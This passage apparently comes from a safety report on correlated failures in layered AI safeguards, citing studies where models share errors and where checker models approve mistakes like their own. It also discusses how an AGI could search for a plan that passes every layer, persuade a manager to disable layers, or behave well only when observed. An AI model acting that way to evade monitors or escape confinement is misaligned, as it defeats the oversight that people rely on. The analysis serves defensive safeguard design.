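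Other tasks show similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers over 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprise makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. According to *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images are statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Their errors had a correlation of 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 even between families.

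In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by vote raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, only 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24 percent. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which fits the idea that hard inputs cause joint failures.

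Nogueira and colleagues also found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found. The studies differ in their tasks and measures, and twelve models are a small sample, so this does not refute the trend, but it is a reason not to assume that every increase in ability will make models' errors more similar.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured seven layered filters and found that no pair's agreement was distinguishable from the level expected with no filter present.

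### When one model checks another

Developers often use one model to grade or monitor another, because people cannot read everything a model produces. If the first model is wrong on 10 percent of tasks and the checker would make the same mistake on half of those, the checker may approve wrong answers on 5 percent of all tasks, however accurate it is on the others.

Kim and colleagues had each model grade other models by comparing their answers with its own. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, marking their correct answers wrong when they differed from its own.

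This favouritism extends beyond a model's own family. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51 percent to 41.

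Hiding which model wrote an answer does not solve the problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to medical questions about images without being told who wrote them. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A copy of a model is therefore a poor checker of the original's work, even if it isn't trying to protect the original.

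Shared errors can also make a layer look more reliable than it is. If a company grades its monitoring system with a model similar to the monitor, it will miss some of the monitor's failures and underestimate how often the monitor fails. Comparing a sample of the grades with human-verified answers would reveal some of the missed failures.

Goel and colleagues worry that people will rely more on AI checkers as mistakes become harder to spot, while the checkers' mistakes are becoming more alike. This is less of a concern where checking is much easier than doing the work, because a model that would have written the same faulty program can still run it and detect the crash. The concern is greater for tasks such as judging whether a long-term plan is safe, where there may be no simple test.

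### A system that looks for shared weaknesses

None of these error rates come from inputs chosen to cause a failure, but an AGI with harmful goals might look for a plan that passes every safeguard. Littlewood and Strigini applied the theory of redundant components to security in 2004 and, by Alotaibi and Ahmed's account, argued that the adversary is the common cause of failure in security.

If two layers each miss 10 percent of harmful plans, independently, only 1 percent of plans get past both. If an AI picks plans at random and can make 100 attempts without consequences, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If it can work out beforehand which plans are in that 1 percent, it needs only one attempt. The layers still fail independently, but multiplying their failure rates no longer gives the risk.

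The protection from layered safeguards depends on whether they share a weakness, how hard it is to find, and how many attempts an AI gets. Suppose 1 percent of the AI's possible plans would succeed, and each failed attempt has a 50 percent chance of leading people to shut the system down for good. If the AI picks plans at random, it succeeds before being shut down with probability 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2 percent. Responding to failed attempts can therefore matter more than adding another layer, though it does little against an AI that can test its plans in private.

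Layers that share no weakness would resist this kind of search, because no single plan would get past them all. An AI might still create a shared weakness, for instance by persuading a manager with authority over several layers to switch them off. Measuring the correlation between the layers' failures in normal operation would not reveal this risk.

### What the studies cannot show about AGI

None of the experiments tested an AGI, and most measured honest mistakes on questions with known answers. The correlation between two models' exam answers doesn't measure the correlation between failures of confinement and monitoring, which fail for different reasons. The 60 percent agreement that Kim and colleagues found can't be converted into a value for the joint-failure formula either, because it measures only how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

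Very low risks are also hard to confirm by testing. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a layer fails no more than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If two such layers fail independently, both will fail together about once in a million trials, but confirming that rate directly would take about three million trials without a joint failure. Engineers assume independence partly to avoid running those trials, but without them they can't check whether the assumption holds at such low failure rates.

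Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures when software on which lives depend must be extremely reliable, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments. Testing is harder still for AGI, since an AGI might behave differently in a test than when it had a real chance to escape.

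These limits do not make independence more plausible. Separate programs and separate models have repeatedly failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent, so a developer who claims that its layers fail independently should have to provide evidence. But the same studies give no reason to assume that failures are fully correlated, and in most of them, adding versions or using more varied models still reduced the number of failures.

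### How to make layers differ

Small differences in how programs or specifications are produced do little to stop them failing in the same way. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults behind correlated failures in software and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to prevent them. Nogueira and colleagues found that different prompts had almost no effect on which tests a program failed. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote formal specifications in two different languages. Using two languages instead of one reduced how often a pair of wrong specifications had the same meaning, but only from 25 to 22 percent on one set of tasks and from 10 to 6 percent on another.

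Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for failures that several parts could share and then change the parts, rather than relying on chance to make designs differ. One aircraft had crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, and a fourth identical part would presumably have vibrated too. Someone designing AI safeguards could check each pair of layers for a single event that would disable both, and change one of the two wherever such an event is plausible.

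Layers can use different mechanisms. A persuasive argument may fool a language model that reads another model's reasoning, but it can't get a physically disconnected computer onto the internet unless it persuades the people who control the connection. Training methods with the same basis make a poor combination because they can fail in the same way. Dung and Mai give this explanation for the failure modes that several current alignment techniques share.

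Using a separate organisation to evaluate a model can also help, because an outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to ignore a problem that would delay a release. But if the evaluator relies on a model that makes the same mistakes as the developer's, the technical weakness remains. The results on shared developers suggest that buying a checker from another company removes only a small part of the overlap in mistakes.

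Layers that act at different times rely on different information. Tests before release may miss behaviour that appears only when millions of people use a system, but monitoring can still catch it. If monitoring also misses it, plans for shutting the system down may limit the damage. An AI that behaves well whenever it might be observed could pass both the tests and the monitoring, so at least one layer, such as a permanent limit on access, should not depend on evidence of bad behaviour.

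Diverse safeguards can be better even if some are less reliable. If two layers each fail 10 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.5, replacing one of them with a layer that fails twice as often, but independently, lowers the rate at which both fail from 5.5 to 2 percent. But accuracy sometimes matters more than diversity. When Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to choose between job applicants, the firms did best with the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike than a random selection.

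### A worked example

An invented example can show how much correlation between layer failures matters compared with an unguarded route or a developer who uses no safeguards. In the example, three routes to catastrophe each arise independently with a probability of 30 percent. Each route has two layers of protection that each fail 10 percent of the time, and a route that arises ends in catastrophe if both layers fail.

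If q is the chance that both layers on a route fail, that route causes a catastrophe with probability 0.3q. The chance that at least one of the three routes causes one is 1 − (1 − 0.3q)³. An unguarded route causes a catastrophe whenever it arises.

| Situation | q on guarded routes | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 1% | 1 − 0.997³ | 0.9% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 1 − 0.9835³ | 4.9% |
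| Full correlation | 10% | 1 − 0.97³ | 8.7% |
| One route unguarded, independent layers on the others | 1% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.997² | 30% |
| Developer with no layers | none guarded | 1 − 0.7³ | 66% |

The risk is almost ten times as high when the layers are fully correlated as when they are independent. It is higher still when one of the three routes is unguarded, even if the layers on the other two are independent. A developer with an unguarded route should guard it before trying to make its existing layers more independent.

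Part of the ranking holds for any numbers. With everything else fixed, increasing the correlation between the layers on a route never lowers the risk, and neither does removing layers.

Whether full correlation or an unguarded route is riskier depends on the numbers. If the third route had only a 3 percent probability of arising, leaving it unguarded would give a total risk of 3.6 percent, while guarding all three routes with fully correlated layers would give 6.2 percent. Full correlation is also riskier if the layers fail often enough. If each route again has a 30 percent probability of arising and each layer fails 70 percent of the time, the total risk is 51 percent under full correlation and 49 percent with one route unguarded.

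The last row assumes that the developer with no layers has an AI as dangerous as the other developers' AIs. If its AI were so weak that each route had a 0.1 percent chance of arising, its risk would be 0.3 percent, lower than that of the developer with independent layers on every route.
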